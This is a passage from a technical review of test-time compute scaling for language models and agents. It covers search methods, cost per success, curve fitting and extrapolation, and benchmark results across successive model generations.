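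*Wider or Deeper?* (Inoue, Misaki et al., 2025) applies the idea within a tree of answers. At each point in the tree, the algorithm chooses between generating a new answer and moving down to an existing one. After moving down, it makes the same choice again from that answer. Good scores below an answer make the algorithm more likely to return to it.

The table compares this adaptive branching with other methods at 128 calls per problem. It gives the percentage of problems GPT-4o solved. For adaptive branching, each column shows the best of three variants.

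| Method | LiveCodeBench | CodeContest | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 37.8 | 37.9 | 15.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 37.8 | 30.1 | 8.7 |
| Standard tree search | 36.7 | 37.5 | 9.0 |
| Adaptive branching, best variant | 39.1 | 40.6 | 14.0 |

Adaptive branching beat repeated sampling by one to three points on the programming benchmarks, though picking the best variant afterwards slightly inflates this gain. On the ARC-AGI puzzles, repeated sampling was still ahead at 128 calls. In an extension of that test to 512 calls with DeepSeek-V3, scores from repeated sampling began to level off, while adaptive branching kept improving and finished higher.

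Sakana AI's *Inference-Time Scaling and Collective Intelligence for Frontier AI* describes a similar pattern on the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. With up to 250 calls to o4-mini, repeated sampling solved 23% of 120 tasks and adaptive branching solved 27.5%, and the gap widened after about 50 calls. A version that also chose among three models for each call solved more than 30%. These figures are pass@k. When a simple rule picked two final answers, the three-model version scored 19.2%.

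Both tests measure the budget in calls. A refinement prompt uses more tokens than a fresh one, so adaptive branching's advantage would be smaller if the budget were measured in tokens.

A poor allocation rule can make a search worse as its budget grows. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) report a tree search whose accuracy fell with more compute on grade-school mathematics and the number puzzle Game24. Without changing the model or its training, they restored steady growth in accuracy mainly by using sequential halving, which tests every candidate equally, drops the worse half, and divides the next part of the budget among the survivors.

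### How much a complicated search adds

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared three methods on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, with a budget of $20 per method for each problem. The first was ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system with tens of settings. The second drew independent samples. The third generated a batch of programs, put a random few that had run without errors into the prompt for the next batch, and repeated this for a few generations without ever selecting programs by score.

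Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the batch method did so on six. One comparison cost more than $70, so the researchers ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, and luck could have decided several of the close results. The simple methods finished in one to three hours, while ShinkaEvolve took about ten, because most of the simple methods' calls can run in parallel.

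Other tests gave similar results. With 50 programs per problem on ten hard optimisation tasks, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. In ten machine-learning competitions with a 24-hour limit, the batch method matched or beat a specialised system called AIDE on six, while independent sampling did so on only two. Using earlier attempts in some way therefore seems to help when a solution needs debugging, even if elaborate selection doesn't.

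The largest gain came from reformulating a problem rather than changing the search. On an inequality about how concentrated a function and its Fourier transform can be, every method improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the researchers rewrote the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions, all three methods reached 0.3482 for the same $20. Expert hints in the prompt also helped ShinkaEvolve, which found the best circle packing in all three runs with them and in one of three without. An hour of a specialist's time can therefore improve results more than a better split of the tokens, and a comparison that gives one method better hints is weak evidence about how to allocate compute.

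### A larger model or more calls to a small one

Snell and colleagues ran a well-known early experiment on the tradeoff between model size and number of calls. They tested PaLM 2-S*, a Google model, on 500 competition math problems, which they sorted into five difficulty levels by how often the model solved each one in 2,048 attempts. For each level and budget, they chose the strategy that did best on separate questions and applied it to the test set.

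One set of strategies combined independent answers with chains of revisions, using a version of the model trained to correct itself. Using the whole budget for revisions worked best on easy questions, and a mixture worked best on harder ones. Choosing the mixture by difficulty matched or beat best-of-N with up to four times less compute, for example 64 samples instead of 256. That saving doesn't count the 2,048 samples per question used to measure difficulty, which took far more compute than the search itself.

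The headline comparison was with a model about 14 times larger that gave one answer per question. To make it fair, the researchers gave both models the same total compute for training and answering together. With training cost 6 × parameters × training tokens and answering cost 4 × parameters × output tokens (including a scorer), a model M times smaller can multiply its answering compute by

$$M + \frac{3}{2}\cdot\frac{D_{\text{train}}}{D_{\text{answer}}}\,(M-1)$$

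where the D terms are the numbers of tokens in training and in answers. The more questions a model answers over its lifetime, the less extra compute the small model gets for each one. The table shows the result for revisions, as the relative change in accuracy from using the small model with extra compute instead of the large one.

| Answer tokens per training token | Extra compute for the small model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
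|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 258× | +21.6% | +27.8% | +11.8% |
| 0.40 | 63× | +16.7% | +3.5% | −11.9% |
| 11 | 16× | +5.4% | −24.3% | −37.2% |

The small model beat the larger one at every difficulty level when it had few questions to answer. With many questions, it won only on easy ones and lost badly on hard ones. Search against a step-by-step scorer did worse than revisions in most of these settings, and no search method made much progress on the hardest fifth of the questions. The larger model had no extra attempts, so the experiment doesn't show the best trade-off between model size and attempts when both models can use them.

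Xing and colleagues found a similar trade-off between model size and number of calls in evolutionary search. Larger models scored higher with the same number of calls, but when compute was measured in arithmetic operations, the frontiers of the 4-, 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 models nearly coincided on the point-placing task, as did those of the two larger models on circle packing. Extra calls can make up for a smaller model only if that model can do the task at all. On the Heilbronn problem, two of the evolutionary systems running Llama-3.1-8B produced no valid program in 512 calls.

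Without a scorer, the small model's answers have to be combined by voting, and the case for many cheap attempts weakens. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, analyse yes-or-no questions on which each agent is only slightly better than chance. Suppose an agent's advantage over chance grows like $x^\beta$ with its compute x. If n agents make independent errors, a majority vote multiplies that advantage by roughly $\sqrt{n}$. With a total budget B, each agent gets B/n, and the group's advantage is proportional to

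$$\sqrt{n}\left(\frac{B}{n}\right)^{\beta} = B^{\beta}\, n^{1/2-\beta}$$

Many small agents therefore score higher than one agent with a large budget if β is below one half, and lower if β is above it. Shared mistakes and information lost in messages between agents reduce the gain from adding agents, so the single agent is better in more cases. Liu and colleagues tested their theory only on simulated agents, not on language models.

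### Training a model for repeated sampling

If a developer knows that users will draw many samples from a model, that should affect how the developer trains it. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, add a term for the number of samples k to the standard training law:

$$\hat{L}(N,D,k) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + \frac{G}{k^{\gamma}}$$

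N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. L is the average of −ln(pass@k) over the problems of a task. The developer has a training budget, 6ND ≤ $C_{\text{train}}$, and a separate budget for answering, 2Nk ≤ $C_{\text{inf}}$, which counts the operations needed per output token. Spending both in full gives

$$\hat{L} = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + B\left(\frac{6N}{C_{\text{train}}}\right)^{\beta} + G\left(\frac{2N}{C_{\text{inf}}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

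In the old law, a larger model's only disadvantage is that it gets fewer training tokens. Here it also gets fewer samples, so the best model is smaller and "overtrained", meaning it is trained on far more than the usual 20 tokens per parameter.

This formula uses the same exponent γ for every model, although pass@k grew more slowly for small models in the Pythia logs, so it could overestimate how well small models do. Roberts and colleagues also fitted a version that predicts accuracy directly. It gives each model a Beta distribution of problem difficulty whose shape depends on the model's predicted loss, so the growth rate can vary. The optimal models under this version are even smaller, which suggests that the fixed exponent isn't the reason small models are favored.

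The experiments used 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters and eight simple tasks, including science questions and filling in the last word of a passage. The researchers fitted both formulas to 85 models trained in more usual proportions, then used them to predict the results of 21 overtrained models. The loss formula was off by 2.8% and the accuracy formula by 8.4%, and both predicted somewhat better results than the models achieved.

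LAMBADA, a last-word prediction task, shows the size of the effect. Both models in the table had the same training and answering budgets.

| | Best model near the usual recipe | Best overtrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 455 million | 37 million |
| Training tokens | 9.4 billion | 115 billion |
| Training tokens per parameter | 21 | 3,100 |
| Samples per question | 2.2 | 27 |
| pass@k | 27.3% | 49.9% |

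The overtrained model won on all eight tasks, though on three of them both models solved less than 2% of the questions. After fine-tuning on SciQ, a set of science questions, the figures rose to 56.1% and 29.0%. Fine-tuning also somewhat reduced the best amount of overtraining.

Roberts and colleagues conclude that a developer who expects repeated sampling should train a smaller model for longer. Their evidence supports this for models below a billion parameters and tasks with an answer key. Their forecasts run up to 10²⁵ training operations, about 400,000 times the largest budget they tested, and they plan to check the recipe at larger scales. Because they report pass@k, the advice assumes a scorer that can find the right answer among the samples. Their formula keeps the training and answering budgets separate, so it doesn't show how much money to move from one to the other.

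### Cost per success

The simplest way to compare existing models is by cost per success. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, it takes 1/p attempts on average to succeed, so the expected cost is c/p. For example, a small model that costs $0.10 per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time costs $0.50 per success, while a large model that costs $0.60 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time costs $0.75 per success.

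The cost per success has to include checking the answers. If testing each answer costs another $0.50, the small model's cost per success rises to $3.00 and the large one's to $1.38. Expensive tests, such as training runs or human review, therefore favour the model that needs fewer attempts.

The formula applies to one problem at a time, and using a benchmark's average success rate in it can badly underestimate the cost. Suppose the small model solves half the problems 50% of the time and the other half 1% of the time. Its average success rate is 25.5%, and dividing the cost of an attempt by that rate gives $0.39 per success. Solving every problem would cost an average of $5.10 per problem, because the hard ones take about 100 attempts each. Giving up after ten attempts lowers the cost per solved problem to $1.06 but leaves 45% unsolved.

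A better plan is to start with the cheap model and switch to a stronger one after repeated failures. On the Beta(0.5, 4.5) benchmark, suppose an attempt by the stronger model costs eight times as much and succeeds 40% of the time. The cheap model starts with twice the chance of success per dollar. After five failures, its chance has fallen from 10% to 5%, so the two models offer equal value per dollar and further calls should go to the stronger one. In practice the switch should come a little later, because a problem the cheap model has failed five times is probably harder than average for the stronger model too.

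Average cost per success also doesn't show what the last few solutions cost. The AI company Imbue (2026) used an evolutionary method to raise Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 88.1% to 95.1%, at an average of $8.71 per task, or $9.16 per solved task. The method solved only 7 more tasks per 100, so each extra solution would cost about $124 if the whole $8.71 went toward the improvement. The actual cost per extra solution is lower, because the plain model's cost must first be subtracted from the $8.71, and that lower figure is the one to compare with the value of solving another task.

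## Extending a fit to larger budgets, other models and other tasks

People usually fit a test-time scaling curve to predict something they haven't measured, such as the score at a budget a hundred times larger, the curve for the next model, or the compute a longer task will need. A formula can closely match every measured score and still give wrong predictions for all of them.

### Three formulas for the same three scores

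Suppose a search reaches an average best score of 0.50 after one call, 0.65 after 10 and 0.75 after 100. A straight line in log N fits these scores well. So do the normal-tail form, which is a mean plus a spread times the exact expected best of N standard normal draws, and a saturating power law, M − cN^(−d), with a fitted ceiling M.

| Calls | Measured | Straight line in log N | Normal tail | Saturating power law |
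|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.508 | 0.499 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.633 | 0.652 | 0.650 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.758 | 0.749 | 0.750 |
| 1,000 | | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 10,000 | | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| 1,000,000 | | 1.26 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

Between 1 and 100 calls, the line stays within 0.02 of the other two curves, which stay within 0.005 of each other. The normal-tail fit implies that single attempts have a standard deviation of about 0.1, so the best of 10 calls, averaged over ten runs, has a standard error of about 0.02. Ten runs are therefore too few to distinguish the line from the other curves. But at 10,000 calls, the line is 0.13 above the nearest curve.

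The line crosses 1 at about 8,600 calls, so it must fail before then if 1 is the highest possible score. If the score has no known maximum, the data don't rule the line out. METR lists log-linear growth as one of two common patterns for returns to spending, and adds that the shape varies between domains. The other pattern, a power law in the score itself, predicts 1.15 at 10,000 calls.

The saturating law has three constants fitted to three points, so it passes through every point exactly and is very sensitive to each. If the score at 100 calls had been 0.74, the law's ceiling would be 0.875 and its forecast for 10,000 calls 0.83. If the score had been 0.76, they would be 1.06 and 0.90. The same change moves the normal-tail forecast only from 0.87 to 0.89.

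### Why a high R² proves little

In this example the straight line has an R² of 0.987, the normal-tail form 0.9998, and the saturating law exactly 1. The straight line's R² is high even though the line predicts an impossible result.

A rising curve fitted to a running best gets a high R² almost automatically, because the running best never falls and any rising curve follows it to some extent. Neighbouring points also share nearly all their attempts, so a plot with hundreds of points may record only two or three actual improvements.

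In the van task, the best score so far improved only twice across the ten programs. A straight line fitted to that score against the logarithm of the attempt number still has an R² of 0.87, but extending it to 1,000 attempts predicts that the parcels will fill an impossible 104% of the van.

### Testing a fit on hidden budgets

A better test hides the scores at large budgets and checks whether the formula can predict them.

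1. Choose the candidate formulas before looking at the large budgets.
2. Fit each one to the small budgets only. The hidden stretch should be as long, on a log scale, as the stretch the real forecast has to cover. A formula that predicts the next tenfold increase correctly may still fail over a thousandfold one.
3. Compare each formula's error with that of the simplest forecast, which is that the score will not improve any further.
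4. Resample whole tasks, and whole runs within each task, then refit everything. Repeating this many times gives the error bars.

The comparison in step 3 gives a skill score:

$$S = 1-\frac{\text{average absolute error of the formula}}{\text{average absolute error of "no further gain"}}$$

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, and one only as accurate as repeating the last value has a skill of 0. Suppose the search above reaches 0.81 at 1,000 calls. Repeating the last value, 0.75, is off by 0.06. The line is off by 0.073, so its skill is −0.22, which is worse than assuming no progress. The normal-tail form has a skill of 0.81 and the saturating law 0.89. A single hidden point can't show which of those two is better, because their forecasts differ by only 0.005.

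The forecast that a score will stay at its last measured value is surprisingly hard to beat. Gains shrink under repeated sampling, so this forecast is often nearly right, and a formula that slightly overestimates the gains is less accurate.

The hidden scores should also come from different attempts than the fitted points. If both come from one pool of 1,000 attempts, a lucky program raises them together and makes the fit look better at predicting the hidden scores than it is. Splitting the pool in half and using one half for each avoids this.

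Error bars from resampling reflect random variation in the tasks and runs, but not the possibility that the formula is wrong. With ten runs in the example above, the saturating law's forecast would have wide error bars, because small changes in the three scores move it a lot. With thousands of runs, both forecasts would have narrow error bars, around 1.01 for the line and 0.86 for the saturating law, although they can't both be right. When several formulas pass the test, the spread between their forecasts is also part of the uncertainty.

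Measured curves can be too noisy to fit or extrapolate. Pinchuk (2026), in *TML-bench*, gave ten openly available models 240, 600 or 1,200 seconds on each of four data-science competitions, with five successful runs per setting. The median score never got worse with more time in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and competition. If time made no difference, three independent medians would be in rising order one time in six, or in about 7 of 40 cases, so extra time did help overall. But the other 17 curves fell at some point, and a growth formula fitted to one of those would be meaningless. The longest budget also came with different instructions, so the curves mix the effects of time and prompt. Pinchuk concludes that curves for individual models probably need more runs.

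### Extending the curve of a research agent

A research agent edits a solution, scores it, keeps the best version and tries again, so its best score rises in steps, as in an evolutionary search. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected such curves from 13 public sources and asked forecasters to extend them. Nine of the sources count towards the totals, including evolutionary searches, 12-hour coding runs and agents with a one-dollar budget.

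Each forecaster received the scores from the first 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of a run and predicted the running best for the rest of the budget. The forecasters included two LLMs and LC-PFN, a neural network built to continue partial learning curves. The table gives their skill, with 95% intervals for the agent runs. The last column shows their skill on the loss curves of ordinary training runs, given the first 20% of each curve.

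| Forecaster | Skill on one agent run | Skill on training losses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.11 (−0.45 to 0.17) | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.05 (−0.26 to 0.14) | 0.65 |
| LC-PFN | −0.08 (−0.21 to 0.06) | 0.62 |

None of them beat a forecast of "no further gain" on a single agent run. The agent figures cover 47 test tasks from the eight sources that publish every evaluation, and adding the ninth source barely changed them. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the full task description raised its error by 27%.

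These scores probably make the LLMs look better than they are. If a run never improves after the cut, predicting "no further gain" has an error of zero and the ratio is undefined, so Zhao and colleagues had to leave those runs out. On them, GPT-5.6 Sol predicted a noticeable improvement 81% of the time and Claude Opus 5 85%, compared with 25% for LC-PFN. Also, one of the two sources where the LLMs consistently did well measures progress as a share of the finished run, which can't be known until the run ends.

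Several runs of the same task contain much more information than one run. For each of 100 test tasks, Zhao and colleagues showed the forecasters the first 20% of every run. The two LLMs predicted the median final score with a skill of 0.33 and 0.34. A simple method based on extreme-value statistics also reached 0.33, so the improvement came from pooling the runs rather than from using LLMs.

They also ranked the tasks by how much improvement was still to come. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rank correlation with the actual gains was 0.72, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is a random one. It was 0.42 with only two runs per task, 0.50 with four and 0.63 with eight. The ordering was no better than chance when it was based on the task description alone, without the curves.

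No method could predict the best final score among the runs. The highest skill was 0.04, with an interval that includes zero. This matters for extending V(N), because V(N) describes the best of many runs. The predictions also covered only a fivefold increase, from 20% of a budget to all of it.

Two sources supply 85 of the 100 tasks, which limits the evidence. Also, at a 10% cut, a conventional machine-learning method trained on other tasks ordered the 100 tasks about as well as Claude Opus 5 did. Still, the results indicate that an exponent fitted to part of one run doesn't transfer even to the rest of that run, while eight or more runs can show which tasks still have room for improvement.

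### The same shape in a different model

If a new model's curve has the same shape as one already fitted, a forecaster needs to measure the new model at only one small budget. Brown and colleagues found some evidence of such a shared shape in 2024. They plotted pass@k against the logarithm of k for models of one family on one task, then slid the curves sideways until they started at the same point. The curves nearly coincided, so within a family, raising pass@k from one level to another takes roughly the same multiple of attempts for every model.

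In the invented search above, suppose a larger model of the same family scores 0.65 on its first call. The smaller model needed 10 calls to reach that score, so the larger one should reach 0.75 after 10 calls, and after 100 calls it should match the smaller one's score after 1,000.

For pass-or-fail problems, a larger model's pass@k curve could have the same shape as a smaller model's, shifted sideways on a logarithmic axis of attempts, if the larger model raises every problem's success rate p by about the same factor. When p is small, pass@k for one problem is close to $1-e^{-pk}$, which depends only on the product pk. If the larger model multiplies every p by 5, it does about as well with 100 attempts as the smaller one does with 500.

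The condition does not hold exactly. A pure shift would leave the exponent d of the exponentiated power law unchanged, but the fits by Schaeffer and colleagues gave exponents from 0.19 to 0.37 for the Pythia models, one of the families in the 2024 comparison. If a model passes 61% of problems with 100 attempts, an exponent of 0.37 predicts that it will pass 91% with 10,000 attempts, while 0.19 predicts 81%. A difference of that size can be hard to see when the curves are plotted on top of each other.

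Evidence across successive generations of models is also mixed. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that curves shifted upward and the largest useful token budget grew, but the gain per token showed no consistent trend. It estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs, on average, about 25 times as much inference compute to match the larger one. Larger models gained more per token on harder, longer tasks, while smaller models gained more on easier ones, so no single shift fits both kinds of task.

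### Seven benchmarks at large budgets

McFadyen and colleagues ran the most thorough test of how these curves differ between models and tasks. They ran three successive Claude Opus models (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three successive GPT models (5, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026, on the same five benchmarks. They also reused AISI data from two sets of cybersecurity tasks, one covering ten models and the other five.

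Every model used the same simple agent program. When a conversation grew too long, the model summarised the earlier part and continued. An agent could submit up to 999 answers in a run. In half the runs, the agent learned after each submission whether its answer was correct, and in the other half it learned only that the system had saved the answer. Each model made five runs per task in each condition.

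The table shows how much the average score rose between the largest budget that published evaluations normally use and the largest budget in the study. The last column gives the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget → tested budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (work in a computer terminal) | 86 | 7.3M → 10M | 1.3 | 9 |
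| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 16M → 30M | 0.3 | 1 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1M → 10M | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64K → 5M | 11.9 | 6 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 100 | 16K → 10M | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench and HealthBench scores both rose by about a point or less, but for different reasons. The TerminalBench budget grew by only 37%, and its score was rising nearly as fast per tenfold increase in budget as FrontierMath's. The HealthBench budget grew more than 600-fold with almost no gain. The gain also depends on the starting budget. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%.

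Gains also differ widely between the six models. The study's two largest average gains are 11.7 ± 11.0 and 11.9 ± 10.4 points, so an exponent fitted to the average curve might not fit any of them.

### Which curves had flattened

By the earlier threshold of 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens, all six models were still improving at the cap on TerminalBench, and all ten were still improving at the cap on the short cybersecurity tasks. On HealthBench, the scores of all six models had flattened within the usual budget.

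On the simulated network attack, the curves for the oldest and newest of five models had both flattened, the oldest at a low score and the newest after completing most of the steps, with little left to gain. A flat curve can therefore mean either that the model has reached its limit or that the benchmark leaves little room for improvement.

On FrontierMath, scores for the two oldest models flattened earlier than scores for the others. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, scores for five of the six models flattened between the usual budget and the cap. SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern.

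The threshold is so strict that chance can decide some of these labels. One point per tenfold increase is 0.3 points over a doubling, or one or two successes out of 500 with 100 tasks and five runs each. On FrontierMath's 12 tasks, a single success in the last doubling gives a slope of 5.5 points per tenfold increase. An earlier AISI analysis of cybersecurity tasks found that each doubling of tokens added about the same number of points, and it included a similar warning that its plateaus could shift with more runs.

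### Feedback and repeated submissions

A curve also depends on what the agent is allowed to do with its tokens. Allowing more than one submission raised the share of tasks solved on all five main benchmarks. The gain ranged from 6 percentage points on FrontierMath to 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. Three submissions were enough for 90% of the gain on FrontierMath and HealthBench, while Humanity's Last Exam took 12 or 13.

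On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25 points when the agent was told whether its answer was right and 9 points when it wasn't. The benefit of feedback was smaller but still clear on SWE-Bench Pro (16 points with feedback, 13 without). Feedback had no reliable effect on the other three benchmarks.

These numbers are based on each run's best submission, even when the agent did not know which one was best. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the results on most benchmarks, most strongly on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. Someone without a scorer to identify the best submission would see a lower curve than the published one.

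*Interaction Scaling* (2026) shows how much the curve can depend on the method, even on the same tasks. It compared best-of-N with an agent that ran and revised its code, using Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 hard programming problems. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, best-of-N solved 80% and the agent 58%. With 5,000 tokens, best-of-N solved 78% and the agent 93%. At 20,000 tokens, every method that used feedback solved at least 97.8%, while best-of-N had levelled off well below 100%. Each problem is worth 6.7 percentage points, so the exact figures are rough, but the curves clearly cross. Nobody could have predicted the agent's curve from the exponent for best-of-N.

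### One long run or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one run at the full budget with ten independent runs that each had a tenth of it. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over the models, and the total budget at which ten short runs overtook one long run.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Ten runs ahead from about |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1 | 78.4 | 23,000 tokens |
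| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7 | 60.6 | 219,000 tokens |
| TerminalBench | 65.7 | 72.0 | 5M–10M tokens |
| FrontierMath | 62.5 | 65.3 | 9M–10M tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3 | 70.1 | 23M–30M tokens |

The first two benchmarks contain questions a model answers without tools, so a short run is enough to produce a complete answer. The other three need an agent to explore files or run code, and a run that stops too early produces nothing useful.

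The HealthBench result needs some caution because an LLM judge graded the answers, and its scores differed from a consensus of two stronger judges by a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. Picking the best of ten answers favors those the judge scored too high, so the winner's curse could explain part of the 28-point gain. The study argues that the errors cancel because they go in both directions, but that only holds for an average. The Humanity's Last Exam result is more reliable, since the judge wrongly accepted only 1 of 2,186 incorrect answers.

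On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting the budget among several runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. The best way to split the budget for an older model can therefore be wrong for a newer one.

### How newer models change the curve

McFadyen and colleagues separated three quantities to see why newer models score higher. Reach is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two runs. Reliability is how often it solves a task within its reach. Efficiency is how many output tokens it needs to solve one. The table gives the fitted difference between the oldest and the newest model on a task of average difficulty.

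| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Reliability (points) | Output tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short cybersecurity tasks | +49 | +22 | −75% |
| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | no clear change |
| TerminalBench | +25 | +15 | −33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +22 | no clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 | no clear change | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | +10 | −19% |

Reach improved on every benchmark and reliability improved on all but one, but token savings were uneven. The FrontierMath figures come from 12 public problems, some of which newer models may have seen in training.

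This breakdown matters for transferring a curve because a pure gain in efficiency would shift the curve sideways. The new model would solve the same tasks as the old one, using the same fraction of the old model's tokens on each. Greater reach instead raises the level at which the curve flattens. Greater reliability also raises the curve, and on three benchmarks it did so mainly for the harder tasks.

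McFadyen and colleagues also measured each model's slope, the number of points it gained per tenfold increase in tokens, from the budget where it began to solve tasks to the budget where its curve flattened. On TerminalBench and on FrontierMath, the newer model had the steeper slope in about 12 of the 15 pairs of models. The pattern was even stronger on the short cybersecurity tasks, but weak or absent on Humanity's Last Exam, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench.

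An exponent measured on an older model is therefore likely to be too low for a newer one on long tasks where the agent can check its work. On short question-answering tasks, it may carry over reasonably well. However, AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of individual tasks, depending on the benchmark. A team that moves to a new model should measure it at several budgets, including at least one large one, instead of shifting the old curve.

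### Tokens and human working time

A forecaster may have no curve for a new task, but AISI found that the time a skilled person would take gives a rough idea of the tokens an agent will need. For each of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks, it compared the fewest tokens any agent had used to succeed with the human completion time. The relationship is a power law with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1.0.

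A task that takes a person 20 hours needs 20 times as many tokens as a one-hour task if the exponent is 1.0, and 8 times as many if it is 0.7. For a task a thousand times longer, the predicted budgets differ by a factor of 8, which is too wide a range for planning an expensive run.

AISI reports significant variation around the trend, and the time a task takes a human is only a proxy for its difficulty. A token cap also makes the fitted exponent too low, because it cuts off the long tasks that need the most tokens and leaves only those that need fewer among the successes.

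AISI's own rule of thumb suggests steeper growth. Under this rule, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week of work. Thousands to billions is an increase of at least 100,000-fold. A week contains only about 10,000 minutes, even counting nights, so the exponent would have to be above 1.2. AISI describes the full analysis as forthcoming, and the 0.7 to 1.0 range is best treated as provisional until that analysis appears.

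This exponent also measures something different from earlier fits. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons for rising compute use. Models are completing larger tasks, which would also cost more for a person to do, and they may also be using more compute relative to the human cost of the same task. The AISI exponent describes the first. It does not measure how much the score on one task will rise with ten times the tokens.

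### Why a benchmark's slope belongs partly to the benchmark

In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues explain why the success rate across a whole benchmark often rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the tokens in a run. On an individual task, the success rate follows an S-shaped curve, rising from low to high over a fairly narrow range of budgets. That range differs from task to task, so the average over the benchmark rises smoothly.

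The slope of score against the logarithm of tokens depends on how widely task lengths vary and on how fast token needs grow with length. Suppose a benchmark's tasks are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one minute to 1,000 minutes of human time, and the tokens needed rise in proportion to that time. Each tenfold increase in tokens then lets the model solve another third of the tasks, adding 33 points. If tokens instead rise as time to the power 0.7, a tenfold increase reaches tasks 27 times as long and adds 48 points. A benchmark whose tasks cover six orders of magnitude instead of three would have half the slope with the same model.

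The line also ends once the budget covers the longest task, or earlier if the model can't do the remaining tasks. A fit to smaller budgets can't predict that point, but the list of task lengths might. A slope measured on one benchmark should therefore be applied only to tasks with a similar spread of lengths.

*AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026) tested agents on chip design by asking them to lay out 40 analog circuits, with a three-hour limit on each attempt. GPT-6 Astra used more tool calls and more time on larger circuits (rank correlations with circuit size of 0.68 and 0.67), and its score fell only slightly. Several open-weight models already used much of their time on the small circuits, and their scores fell steeply as the circuits grew. GLM-5.3 Flash ran out of time in 51 of 120 attempts. The limit kept these models' compute from rising much with circuit size, so a power law fitted to their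 logs would give an exponent close to zero that reflects the time limit rather than the difficulty of the work.

### Tasks that do not respond to compute

AISI observes that extra compute helps most when agents can check their work and recover from mistakes, as in code, cybersecurity and mathematics. The gains may be weaker where feedback is missing, delayed or noisy, as it is in HealthBench. However, McFadyen and colleagues point out that HealthBench's flat curve could also come from the model lacking medical knowledge, from the judge, or from an agent program that doesn't suit the task.

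*InfoOrgBench* (2026) tests whether agents can organise scattered information into a coherent hierarchy. Setting GPT-5.6 Terra to high reasoning effort used 12% more tokens and changed the average score by −1.0 points, with a 95% interval from −3.0 to +0.7. Combining three runs cost three times as much and changed the score by −0.2 points with consensus and +0.5 points with majority vote.

Using the answer key to choose the best of the three runs would have added 4.5 points, but the agent had no way to tell which run was best. On a task like this, the score rises with budget if a perfect scorer picks the answer but stays flat with the selection methods a user has, so an exponent fitted on a programming benchmark would predict gains that the user would not get. One can check for this with a small test that runs the new task a few times at two widely separated budgets and picks the answer by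 whatever method will be available in real use.

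## Using the curves to forecast AI capability

Most forecasts of AI progress plot one score per model against release date and extend the trend. If the scores depend on how much compute the tester allowed, so does the trend. Suppose an older model solves 40% of a benchmark with $1 of compute per task and 45% with $100, and its successor solves 50% and 80% at the same budgets. A tester who allows $1 measures 10 points of progress, and one who allows $100 measures 35. A forecaster therefore has to choose a compute budget as well as a date.

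### Time horizons at two token budgets

Many forecasts use the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with a given probability. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the usual procedure, which covers more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Contractors do most of the tasks to establish the human times, and each agent attempts every task six times. METR then fits an S-shaped logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which that curve crosses 50%.

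A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, which agents usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across such tasks, so the odds on any one of them can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it solved about a third on every attempt, failed another third on every attempt and was inconsistent on the rest.

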